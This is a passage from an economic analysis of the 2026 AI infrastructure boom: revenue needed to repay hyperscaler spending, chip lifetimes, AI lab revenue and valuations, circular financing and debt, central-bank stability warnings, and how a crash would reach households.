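| 5 years | $144bn | $72bn | $360bn |
| 7 years | $103bn | $72bn | $291bn |

The formula gives a slightly high result because it charges 10% on the full $720 billion every year, even after the owners have earned some of it back. Treating the spending like a loan repaid in five equal annual instalments lowers the result from $360 billion to about $317 billion.

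It also covers only one year's spending. Under the five-year assumptions, every dollar spent requires 50 cents of revenue a year. If the hyperscalers spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, the spending from those two years alone will require about $865 billion of revenue a year once everything is running.

Companies can also earn a return on AI spending without selling AI. Meta, for instance, can benefit if AI makes its advertising more effective, and any company can benefit if AI cuts its costs. These gains are real but hard to separate from growth that would have happened anyway.

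### How long a chip earns money

Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the annual cost is about the same as if everything lasted eight years, and $720 billion of spending on this mix would need about $271 billion of revenue a year. If the servers last only three years, the revenue needed rises to about $401 billion.

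A chip can become unprofitable long before it breaks. Suppose a server costs $240, brings in $100 in its first year and costs $20 a year to run. New chips do the same work more cheaply, so the price its owner can charge falls every year. If the price falls 10% a year, the server earns $349 after running costs over six years, more than its purchase price. If it falls 30% a year, the server earns only $177 after running costs in five years, and in the sixth its revenue no longer covers those costs.

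The accounts would show a profit at first in both cases. Six-year depreciation charges $40 a year, so in its first year the server makes $100 − $20 − $40 = $40. If prices fall 30% a year, the profit drops to $10 in the second year and becomes an $11 loss in the third. While a company is buying more servers every year, a large part of its fleet is new and profitable on paper, including servers that will never earn back their cost.

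Alphabet's accounts have the same delay. On the assumptions above, its $51.4 billion of third-quarter spending adds only about $6.5 billion a year to depreciation. The largest companies' strong earnings in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the recent spending will pay off.

The prices customers pay to rent computing power are better evidence on chip life. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts, according to its stock-market filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Customers pay extra for quick access when capacity is scarce, and scarcity keeps older chips in use. That supports the longer chip lives for now, but the hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end the scarcity.

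### What customers pay for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two largest companies whose business is almost entirely AI. The table shows their recognised revenue, which is revenue recorded for services already delivered, by quarter. Anthropic's figures come from its filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports, summarised in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

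| Recognised revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Latest quarter × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $68bn |
| OpenAI | about $3.8bn | about $6.7bn | $10bn | $40bn |
| Together | about $5bn | about $18bn | $27bn | $108bn |

Their combined revenue grew about fivefold in a year. At the third-quarter pace, it comes to $108 billion a year, or 30% of the $360 billion in the illustration. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because much of the equipment they are paying for in 2026 will not run until 2027 or later.

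News reports often give a larger number, the annualised run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year. The period can be a quarter, a month or even a day, as *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) points out. OpenAI calculates its run rate by combining its active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its other services, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion, about 25% more than four times its third-quarter revenue, because sales had grown during the quarter.

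In September several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts it at $50 billion and attributes the difference to an attempt to make the company comparable with Anthropic. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules, but the difference makes Anthropic's lead in the table above look bigger than it would if both companies used the same method. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue might have been about $14 billion under Anthropic's method, assuming the same ratio of 70 to 50.

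### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding the hyperscalers' cloud revenue to the laboratories' revenue would count many dollars twice. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic then spends much of its revenue on computing, some of it bought from the same companies. Computing took 48 cents of every dollar of revenue in the second quarter, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026). If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays a cloud company $48, the two companies' revenues add up to $148, but the customer spent only $100.

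The required revenue of $360 billion has to reach the owners of the data centres, and AI laboratories pass on only part of what their customers pay. If all of it came through laboratories that passed on the same share as Anthropic did in the second quarter, customers would have to spend about $750 billion a year. The true figure is lower, because hyperscalers also sell AI directly and use it in their own products.

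OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was 109% of its revenue in the third quarter, so it spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. It can therefore pay cloud companies more than its revenue would support, as long as investors cover the difference.

Cloud sales were strong in the autumn. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports rapid growth at both companies, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes similar demand at Amazon. Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double its sales in two years. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that customers who buy AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing. If so, AI sales alone would understate the return on the spending. But cloud growth also includes what the laboratories spend, so the two partly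 measure the same demand.

### Order backlogs

A cloud company's order backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. A backlog is strong evidence of future revenue if the customers can pay.

Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $121 billion is for Google's cloud, which counts it as future business. Parekh reports that another $161 billion is for five-year leases on Google-designed chip systems supplied through Broadcom. These suppliers' backlogs therefore depend partly on how much AI Anthropic can sell, so treating them as separate evidence from Anthropic's own growth would be double-counting.

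The commitments equal 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Rijo describes them as stretching over the next two decades, but they are not spread evenly. The five-year leases alone would average $32 billion a year. If spread evenly over 20 years, all the commitments together would cost about $45 billion a year, which Anthropic already earns.

Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and similar obligations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that they extend past 2031. This weakens the argument that hyperscalers could simply build more slowly if AI disappointed, because even if they cut back on new projects, they would still have to honour or renegotiate the contracts they have signed.

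### What investors pay for a dollar of earnings

Even if the data centres pay for themselves, the shares could still be too expensive, because their prices already reflect expectations of large profits above the required return.

In June 2026 the American market's ten-year price-to-earnings ratio was above 40, close to its dot-com peak of 43.5. By 23 November the ratio was probably slightly lower, because the S&P 500 was about 2% below its late-June level and strong recent quarters had raised the ten-year average of earnings.

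Because this ratio uses average earnings over a decade, it is higher when earnings have grown quickly. A ratio of 40 would equal about 30 times the latest year's earnings if real earnings had grown 7% a year over the decade, and about 25 times if they had grown 12%. The market traded at 35 times the latest year's earnings in March 2000, so relative to current profits it was probably cheaper in 2026.

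Shares looked even cheaper on the forward ratio, which uses expected earnings for the next year, because analysts expected profits to keep growing. If the five largest companies' share of profits matched their share of the index as closely as the top ten's did, they were not unusually expensive relative to their earnings either.

The shares look much more expensive against free cash flow than against earnings. At their mid-June prices, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were together worth about $9.75 trillion. That was 65 times the combined free cash flow of all four hyperscalers in the year to June, and 156 times their free cash flow in the year to September. The ratio rose so sharply because the companies were investing so much, and it would fall again if the investment paid off. But it shows how much the case for these shares depends on earnings, which have so far looked better because depreciation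 spreads the cost of the investment over several years.

Forward ratios also depend on the accuracy of earnings forecasts. Owen Lamont calculated that since 1985 analysts have on average predicted earnings growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, while actual growth was about 7%, Lichtenberg reports. Over five years, 13% annual growth raises earnings by 84%, while 7% raises them by 40%. An investor who relied on the forecast would therefore have paid 31% more than intended for each dollar of earnings in the fifth year. Drawing on research by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, Lamont thinks good profits lead investors to expect them to continue. In the second quarter of 2026, however, earnings grew much faster than analysts had forecast.

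### The growth implied by Anthropic's share price

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Landymore writes that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. By 4 December the shares were trading 45% above the IPO price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

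It is possible to work backwards from such a price to the revenue that would justify it. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year for ten years, and that the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares in that time. Then

revenue needed in year ten = price today × 1.10¹⁰ / (final price-to-earnings ratio × profit margin)

Suppose also that in ten years investors will pay 25 times earnings, a generous price for a company that large. The table starts from the $68 billion of annualised revenue and shows the results for two profit margins after all costs and taxes.

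| Value of the company | Profit margin in year ten | Revenue needed in year ten | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5tn (listing price) | 25% | $620bn | 25% |
| $1.5tn (listing price) | 15% | $1.04tn | 31% |
| $2.2tn (4 December) | 25% | $900bn | 30% |
| $2.2tn (4 December) | 15% | $1.50tn | 36% |

Anthropic would need to grow 25% a year to reach $620 billion in revenue, and it grew 47% in a single quarter. If its revenue doubled in the first year, it would need to grow only about 18% a year after that. But $620 billion is about 2% of the present American economy, and companies find it much harder to keep growing quickly once they are that big. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly a great deal.

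The margin matters as much as the growth. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. A lasting margin of 25% after all costs and taxes would be well above anything the company has achieved, although its use of expensive short-term computing may prove temporary.

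The price could still be right. It would be reasonable for a company that becomes one of the largest in the world and keeps good margins, but much too high for one that grows just as large while a price war cuts its margins.

### More use at lower prices

The best evidence for the optimists is that customers have kept buying more as prices fell. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Higher usage and other growth must therefore have added about $6 billion, about ten times the loss from lower prices.

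Anthropic's existing customers account for much of this growth. By September, those it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the past 12 months, including about 250 that had spent over $10 million. The increase suggests that businesses find the product useful, although some may still be experimenting and could cut back later. The revenue is also somewhat concentrated, with the five largest customers providing about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

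OpenAI has far more users but earns little from most of them. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay. Consumers provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, or $5 billion in the third quarter, which is about $17 a year per weekly user. Another 5% of those users paying $200 a year would add $12 billion a year. Advertising can also bring in money from people who will never subscribe, and it reached a run rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days.

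The same report shows how quickly prices can fall. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 4 September and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol matched Astra on difficult software tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. At that price, customers would have to buy about five times as much of this work to spend the same amount.

A price cut's effect on profits depends on why it happens. If a new model needs a fifth of the computing power, a laboratory can charge a fifth of the price and keep the same margin. But the data centre's owner then needs five times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. Meta expects to make Muse, its family of AI models, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would make Muse easier to run at a profit, but demand would have to grow more than tenfold to fill the same machines.

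Competition determines who keeps the savings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth partly to "aggressive price cuts". That growth soon stopped. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's plan. The recently released GPT-6.2 had disappointed some early testers, and Google's new Neon model was winning customers. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI had expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year.

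Two flat months are too few to show that demand for AI has stalled. OpenAI's run rate had already risen from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $40 billion in August, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Even if the run rate stays at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. But the pause supports Jeremy Grantham's argument about competition. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, yet its run rate stopped growing after one poorly received model, which suggests that many customers will move their spending to whichever lab offers the best model for the price.

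Whether competition among the hyperscalers pushes down the price of computing matters more to them than which laboratory wins. If a price war reduced their margin from 60% to 40%, the revenue needed to pay for 2026's spending would rise from $360 billion a year to $540 billion. The increase would be slightly smaller if the margin stayed at 60% but their equipment lasted three years instead of five.

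## How borrowing and circular financing could spread losses

If AI earns too little to cover the cost of the data centres, debt can spread the losses beyond shareholders. A company that borrows promises fixed payments. If it misses them, its lenders lose money too, and some of those lenders have debts of their own.

### From buybacks to share and bond sales

AFP contrasted the borrowing in June with earlier share buybacks, which had returned spare cash to shareholders. By June, several of the companies needed their cash for data centres and were asking investors for more.

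Alphabet said it was raising $80 billion in its June share sale, according to the Associated Press. Fortune wrote later that month that the company had netted nearly $85 billion, so the sale probably grew after the announcement.

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion by going public. Together, it and Alphabet raised about $171 billion from shareholders. Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds, its first debt sale since the AI boom began. SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds, and Amazon had sold $54 billion in the United States and Europe in March, bringing the three companies' bond sales to $104 billion.

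Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz, joked that a company can take its shareholders to Mars, while bond investors ask "where is my coupon?", meaning their interest payment. SpaceX's bonds began losing value within days of the sale.

### Oracle's weaker position

Oracle had borrowed heavily before the others started. At the end of November 2025 it had a little over $100 billion of debt, nearly twice its yearly revenue. The rating agencies S&P and Moody's both rated it two steps above "junk", the grade for bonds with a substantial risk of default. Many insurers and bond funds limit how much junk debt they hold, so a two-step downgrade could force some of them to sell Oracle's bonds even if the company had never missed a payment.

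In December 2025 the Bank of England listed Oracle's credit default swaps among its warning signs and noted that Oracle kept less free cash from each dollar of sales than some larger rivals, as The Edge Singapore reported. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, and its spread is the yearly premium. The spread gives a rough estimate of how likely investors think a default is:

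yearly chance of default ≈ spread / (1 − share of the debt that lenders would recover)

If insuring $100 of bonds costs $1.50 a year and lenders would recover 40% after a default, the implied chance of default is 1.5% / 0.6 = 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. This estimate tends to be too high, because sellers of the insurance want a profit and some buyers use it to bet against AI companies in general, which raises the price.

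### Whether the debt was still modest

By November central banks had published figures good enough to test Brent Fredberg's description of the companies' debt in June as "relatively modest".

The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The total including chipmakers and data-centre operators is more than the British government borrows. The Federal Reserve counts more kinds of debt and more borrowers. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives most of the Fed figures in this table.

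| What the central bank counts | Borrowers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bond sales in 2026 (Bank of England) | Hyperscalers | over $305bn |
| Debt issued in 2026, to October (Fed) | All advanced computing | over $680bn |
| Public debt outstanding in October (Fed) | All advanced computing | over $1.1tn |
| Debt on balance sheets (Fed) | Seven large technology companies | about $800bn |
| Leases signed but not yet begun (Fed) | The same seven | over $1tn |
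| Guarantees and purchase contracts (Fed) | The same seven | over $2tn |
| Debt and commitments together (Bank of England) | Hyperscalers | just over $4tn |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some debts several times. The Fed's seven companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Bank of England's hyperscalers are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026).

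Sources disagree about when the seven companies' debt reached $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says it had passed that amount by the end of June, but Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that it would do so before the end of the year. Even on the earlier date, the debt was less than 6% of the combined market value of Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, so Fredberg's word seems fair.

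However, cash is a better measure of safety than market value, which would shrink in the crash that lenders worry about. At 5% interest, $800 billion of debt costs $40 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers spent more than five times that on capital projects in the third quarter alone, so a small cut in construction would cover the interest. Their free cash flow was still positive, at $62 billion in the year to September, so as a group they could have paid for that year's construction without borrowing, though with little left for dividends and buybacks.

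New bonds of $305 billion are almost five times the four companies' free cash flow, although the bond total also includes Oracle and SpaceX. If the four raise their capital spending to about $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, they will have to bring in at least $200 billion more cash from their businesses to break even. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need still more outside money that year.

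Fredberg was therefore right about the strongest companies in June, and in November he was still right about the debt on their balance sheets. He was wrong about Oracle, and his description no longer fitted the boom as a whole. AI-related borrowing in the first ten months of 2026 was about five times the total for all of 2023. Its share of the bonds sold by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from less than 6% to about 31%. (The Bank of England's equivalent figure is only 8%, but it covers just the hyperscalers and compares them with highly rated issuers worldwide.)

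### A circular deal, step by step

Circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers, can make the demand that borrowers are counting on to repay this debt look larger than it is.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up that has no customers yet, and the start-up spends it all on chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make and last five years. Leaving out taxes, the two companies' accounts show this:

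| Stage | Chipmaker | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Investment | Swaps $10bn of cash for $10bn of shares | Receives $10bn of cash |
| 2. Chip purchase | Records $10bn of revenue and $7bn of profit | Swaps $10bn of cash for $10bn of chips |
| 3. One year later | Keeps the shares on its books at $10bn | Records $2bn of depreciation and no revenue |
| 4. Failure | Writes off the $10bn of shares | Closes, and its creditors sell the chips |

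Both sets of accounts can be legal, even though no one outside the two companies has paid for anything after the second stage. If they were one company, its accounts would show $3 billion spent on chips for its own use and no revenue. The deal shows that the start-up wants chips, but not that anyone wants what it will make with them. By the rough formula in the previous section, the start-up would need about $5 billion a year from outside customers to justify the purchase.

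If the start-up fails, the chipmaker loses $10 billion on the shares after making $7 billion on the chips, so its overall loss is the $3 billion it spent making the chips. The chipmaker's shareholders can lose far more. If they thought the $7 billion profit would recur every year and paid 25 times earnings for it, the deal added $175 billion to the chipmaker's market value. That added value can disappear when the start-up closes, even though the companies lost only $3 billion of real resources.

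Borrowing makes the deal larger and brings in lenders. Some chipmakers give a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if used chips sell for less than an agreed amount. Suppose the start-up also borrows to buy chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth $12 billion in three years. If they then sell for $5 billion, the chipmaker owes $7 billion. Used chips are likely to sell for so little only when demand for computing is weak, so the chipmaker would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

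### Two deals from late 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. Under the announced terms, Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion. These investments could cover at most half of the purchase, so Anthropic had to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

The $30 billion of computing looked hard to afford at the time, because it equaled more than five years of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, it equaled less than two quarters of revenue. By then, Anthropic's customers could pay for the computing, so an arrangement that had looked circular depended mostly on outside demand.

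In a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install chips from AMD that draw six gigawatts of power, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI receives the shares in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of them $600. At that price, the full stake would be worth $96 billion.

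In effect, AMD offered a discount and paid it in shares. If the shares do well, OpenAI can sell some to help pay for chips, at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company. If AI shares crash, the discount shrinks or disappears, just when other investors are less willing to fund OpenAI.

### The defence of vendor finance

Suppliers have long helped customers pay for their products. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft engine makers help airlines finance engines. A supplier often understands a new industry better than a bank does, and without its money a promising customer might have to wait years to grow. Supporters of the AI deals add that the demand is real, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about fivefold in a year.

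This is a good defence of the practice, but the risk is still unusual. A carmaker's customers repay their loans out of wages from thousands of different employers. An AI start-up repays its loan from AI revenue, which also drives the supplier's sales and share price, so the loan and the supplier's business are likely to go bad together. In the late 1990s, the American telephone-equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new telecom companies, and it later lost billions of dollars as they failed before demand for the internet had grown enough to sustain them.

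A simple test is whether a customer earns enough from outsiders to pay its suppliers. Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent about half of its revenue on computing, while OpenAI's suppliers still depended partly on investors' money. Most private start-ups do not publish the figures needed for this test. That is one reason the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote in the foreword to its November review that circular financing makes demand "hard to gauge" (ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026)).

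### Data centres that belong to someone else

A hyperscaler can also use a data centre without borrowing to build it. A developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one project and its debts. The vehicle borrows the money to build the data centre, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease. Lenders accept the deal because the rent will come from one of the richest companies in the world. Until the lease begins, the hyperscaler discloses the commitment in the notes to its accounts but records no debt for it on its balance sheet.

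Meta used such a vehicle for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana that will cost about $27 billion. Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025, funds run by the private-credit firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta will rent the site for an initial four years and can then renew. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the site's value, up to a limit. Meta would therefore have to pay to leave when data centres are cheap, which is also when it is most likely to want to leave.

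Promises like these make up most of the Fed's $3 trillion. They include take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the Bank of England's $4 trillion also includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, along with existing debt.

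Neither figure is a forecast of losses, because the companies get computing in return for most of these payments and many guarantees will never cost them anything. The Fed also adds up future payments without discounting them. For example, $1 trillion of leases paid in 20 equal yearly installments of $50 billion is worth about $623 billion today at a 5% interest rate. But even after a large discount, the seven companies' commitments are much larger than the debt Fredberg was talking about.

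### From missing revenue to lenders' losses

Suppose a vehicle builds a data centre for $10 billion. Its owners put in $1 billion, a private-credit fund lends $2 billion, and insurers buy $7 billion of bonds that the vehicle must repay before the fund's loan. The tenant is a small cloud company that rents computing power to an AI laboratory. Losses from a shortfall in AI revenue could spread in five steps.

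1. The laboratory earns less than it planned and cannot pay for all the computing it ordered.
2. The cloud company still owes its full rent. It has no other large business to cover the gap, so it defaults.
3. The vehicle finds a new tenant at a much lower rent, and the data centre is now worth $6 billion.
4. The owners lose their $1 billion and the fund its $2 billion. The insurers lose the remaining $1 billion, about 14% of what they lent.
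5. If the fund had itself borrowed from a bank, it has to repay the bank out of its other loans.

Losses are more likely to spread from a fund to its bank when many of the fund's loans could fail for the same reason. A fund with 50 unrelated loans can easily repay its bank after one of them fails. But if 20 of the 50 depend on AI revenue, several may fail in the same year, and then the bank loses money too.

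The path changes if a company like Microsoft is the tenant or has guaranteed the rent. Microsoft would keep paying out of its other profits, so its shareholders would bear the loss and the lenders would lose nothing. The Fed has said that large technology companies may absorb the losses of weaker ones. Such guarantees make a moderate disappointment less dangerous for the financial system. In a severe one, many guarantees could fall due at once, and the hyperscalers would have to cut other spending to pay them.

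Lenders can also lose money without a default. When investors lose confidence, bond prices fall, and funds that promised to return money quickly may have to sell. Private-credit funds usually limit withdrawals because they cannot sell their loans quickly. If a fund pays out at most 5% of its money per quarter and investors ask for 20%, each gets a quarter of what they asked for. The limit prevents forced sales, but it can also frighten investors in similar funds into asking for their money early. 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Fed's November report, that some American private-credit funds were already limiting withdrawals in the autumn of 2026 and that more money was leaving them than coming in.

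Hedge funds could spread losses to markets that have nothing to do with AI. A fund that borrows to hold both AI shares and government bonds may have to sell bonds when its shares fall, because bonds are easier to sell. The Bank of England saw a small version of this in November 2026. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which amplified the swings in share prices, but the effect on other markets was limited. But that was a mild test, because AI companies were still paying their debts even as their share prices fell.

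### Which exposures are known

Public bonds are the easiest part to measure, because their prices and amounts are available every day. Large companies also disclose the total of their leases and purchase commitments. The Fed says only that private credit deals make the full amount of AI debt hard to measure.

The riskier debts and ownership stakes in data-centre vehicles belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, other private-debt vehicles and business development companies (American funds that lend mostly to smaller firms). The Fed named these groups without saying how much each holds. Life insurers deserve particular attention because, according to 樊, the largest were using about as much borrowed money as they ever had. An insurer with $100 of assets and $92 of obligations has only $8 to absorb losses, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out half of that $8.

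The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, data-centre vehicles, private-credit vehicles and utilities. A 5% loss on that would be about $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan Chase earned in 2025. Spread across all the big banks, it would hurt but not ruin them. The total is hard to interpret, though, because it combines lending to Microsoft with lending to little-known developers, and losses would depend on how much went to the weakest borrowers.

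Overlapping exposures make possible losses even harder to estimate. Suppose a bank lends $60 million to a fund, the fund lends $100 million to a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a $120 million lease on the building. The three exposures add up to $280 million, but they all relate to the same building, and the loss on it cannot exceed what it cost.

Barr argued that this uncertainty can make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may withdraw from all of them. Better disclosure could therefore reduce the danger even if the loans stayed the same.

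### The central banks' warnings

The Bank of England reported in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI infrastructure spending might exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half of the money would come from outside the companies doing the spending, mostly as debt. By July 2026, risks in share prices and private credit had persisted and in some cases grown, and investors were using much more borrowed money to hold shares, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

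At the start of July, AI dominated the ECB's annual forum for central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers* (Pearl, 2026) collects remarks that Reuters reported from the meeting. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the internet turned out better than anyone had imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble". Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair, was more enthusiastic and said the AI revolution was in its "first to second inning". Itay Goldstein, who had warned of an AI bubble a few days earlier, said trading algorithms might learn to manipulate prices together and so create bubbles of their own, which is a separate danger from AI shares being overpriced.

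In its next report, published on 26 November, the Bank of England said that AI investment had supported global growth, but that the financing had expanded very rapidly in a form that was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026)). This made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The Bank was also concerned that several weaknesses might cause problems at the same time, because energy prices, government debt and interest rates were all causing strain. It did not predict a crash, and it judged that the British financial system had been resilient so far.

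The Fed's report of 13 November contained its first section on borrowing for data centres. The Fed compared the boom with the telecom investment of the 1990s and found that the pace of investment might soon be faster. It noted that, unlike in the telecom boom, the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. The Fed considered American banks sound, with capital near record levels. Investors were not demanding much extra interest from companies, since the gap between the yields on highly rated corporate bonds and government bonds had barely changed.

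In a survey for the same report, 20 of 23 market contacts named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from half of the 20 contacts in the spring. The rise is weak evidence of growing concern about debt in particular, because some respondents were thinking of high share prices or of cyberattacks that use AI.

In its review of 18 November, the ECB also thought that banks could absorb a shock but that some other financial firms were more vulnerable, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). It warned that a sudden change of mind about AI would now hit European lenders too, because American technology companies had begun to sell bonds in euros, as Amazon did in March (Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026)).

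Central banks publish these reports to list what could go wrong, so a warning in one of them is weak evidence that a crash is near. Their agreement about the weak points is more informative. In November the Fed and the ECB both had more confidence in banks than in the funds and insurers around them. Before 2008, by contrast, much of the danger was inside the banks. Banks take deposits and run the payment system, so losses elsewhere are usually easier for the economy to bear. But banks also lend to many of those funds, and central banks know much less about the funds than about the banks.

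## How a crash would reach households and whether the damage would be a record

In a crash, shareholders lose money before any lender does, and American households own more of the country's shares than any other group. People who own no shares could suffer too, because shareholders who have lost money spend less at local businesses and struggling technology companies build fewer data centres.

### Who owns the shares

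AFP wrote in June that a huge portion of Americans hold shares, either directly or through retirement accounts such as 401(k)s, the savings plans that many employers offer. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of American families owned shares in some form in 2022, though only about a fifth owned any directly.

Most of these families own fairly little stock. The median family with shares owned about $52,000 worth, while the average was more than nine times higher because a few families own so much. According to the Fed, the richest 10% of households own almost 90% of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half own about 1%.

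If share prices fell 40%, the median shareholding family would lose about $21,000, which could delay someone's retirement. But most of the losses would fall on rich people who could still pay their bills. The harm to everyone else would depend largely on how much the rich cut their spending.

Households had plenty of room to cut their spending. Share values have more than doubled relative to income since 2010, and the gains have helped households to spend more, according to *Progress and peril*, a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

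### How much less people would spend

The wealth effect is the change in household spending caused by a change in household wealth. It is hard to measure because shares often rise when the economy is improving, and people whose pay rises would spend more even if they owned no shares. A simple comparison of share prices and spending would therefore exaggerate the effect.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing places within the United States. When share prices rise nationally, people in an area with a lot of stock wealth gain more than people elsewhere. If they spend some of the gain close to home, restaurants and shops there should hire more staff. The extra local spending should not affect hiring at a local factory that sells to the whole country.

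The data fitted this pattern. Jobs and pay grew in businesses with local customers, while employment did not change in industries that sell to more distant customers. The second result matters because if the areas with many shareholders had been booming for some other reason, their factories would probably have hired more too.

From these results, the economists estimated that people spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. A 20% rise in share prices would raise total pay by at least 1.7% and total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, unless the central bank acted against it.

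Using the estimate for a crash assumes that people cut their spending after losses as much as they raise it after gains. They might cut it more if the crash also made them fear for their jobs. They might cut it less because many shareholders have not yet raised their spending to match their latest gains. The S&P 500 rose 20.9% in the year to June 2026, so a 17% fall would only have returned them to the wealth they had a year earlier.

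### From lost share value to lost spending

The cut in spending after a crash is roughly

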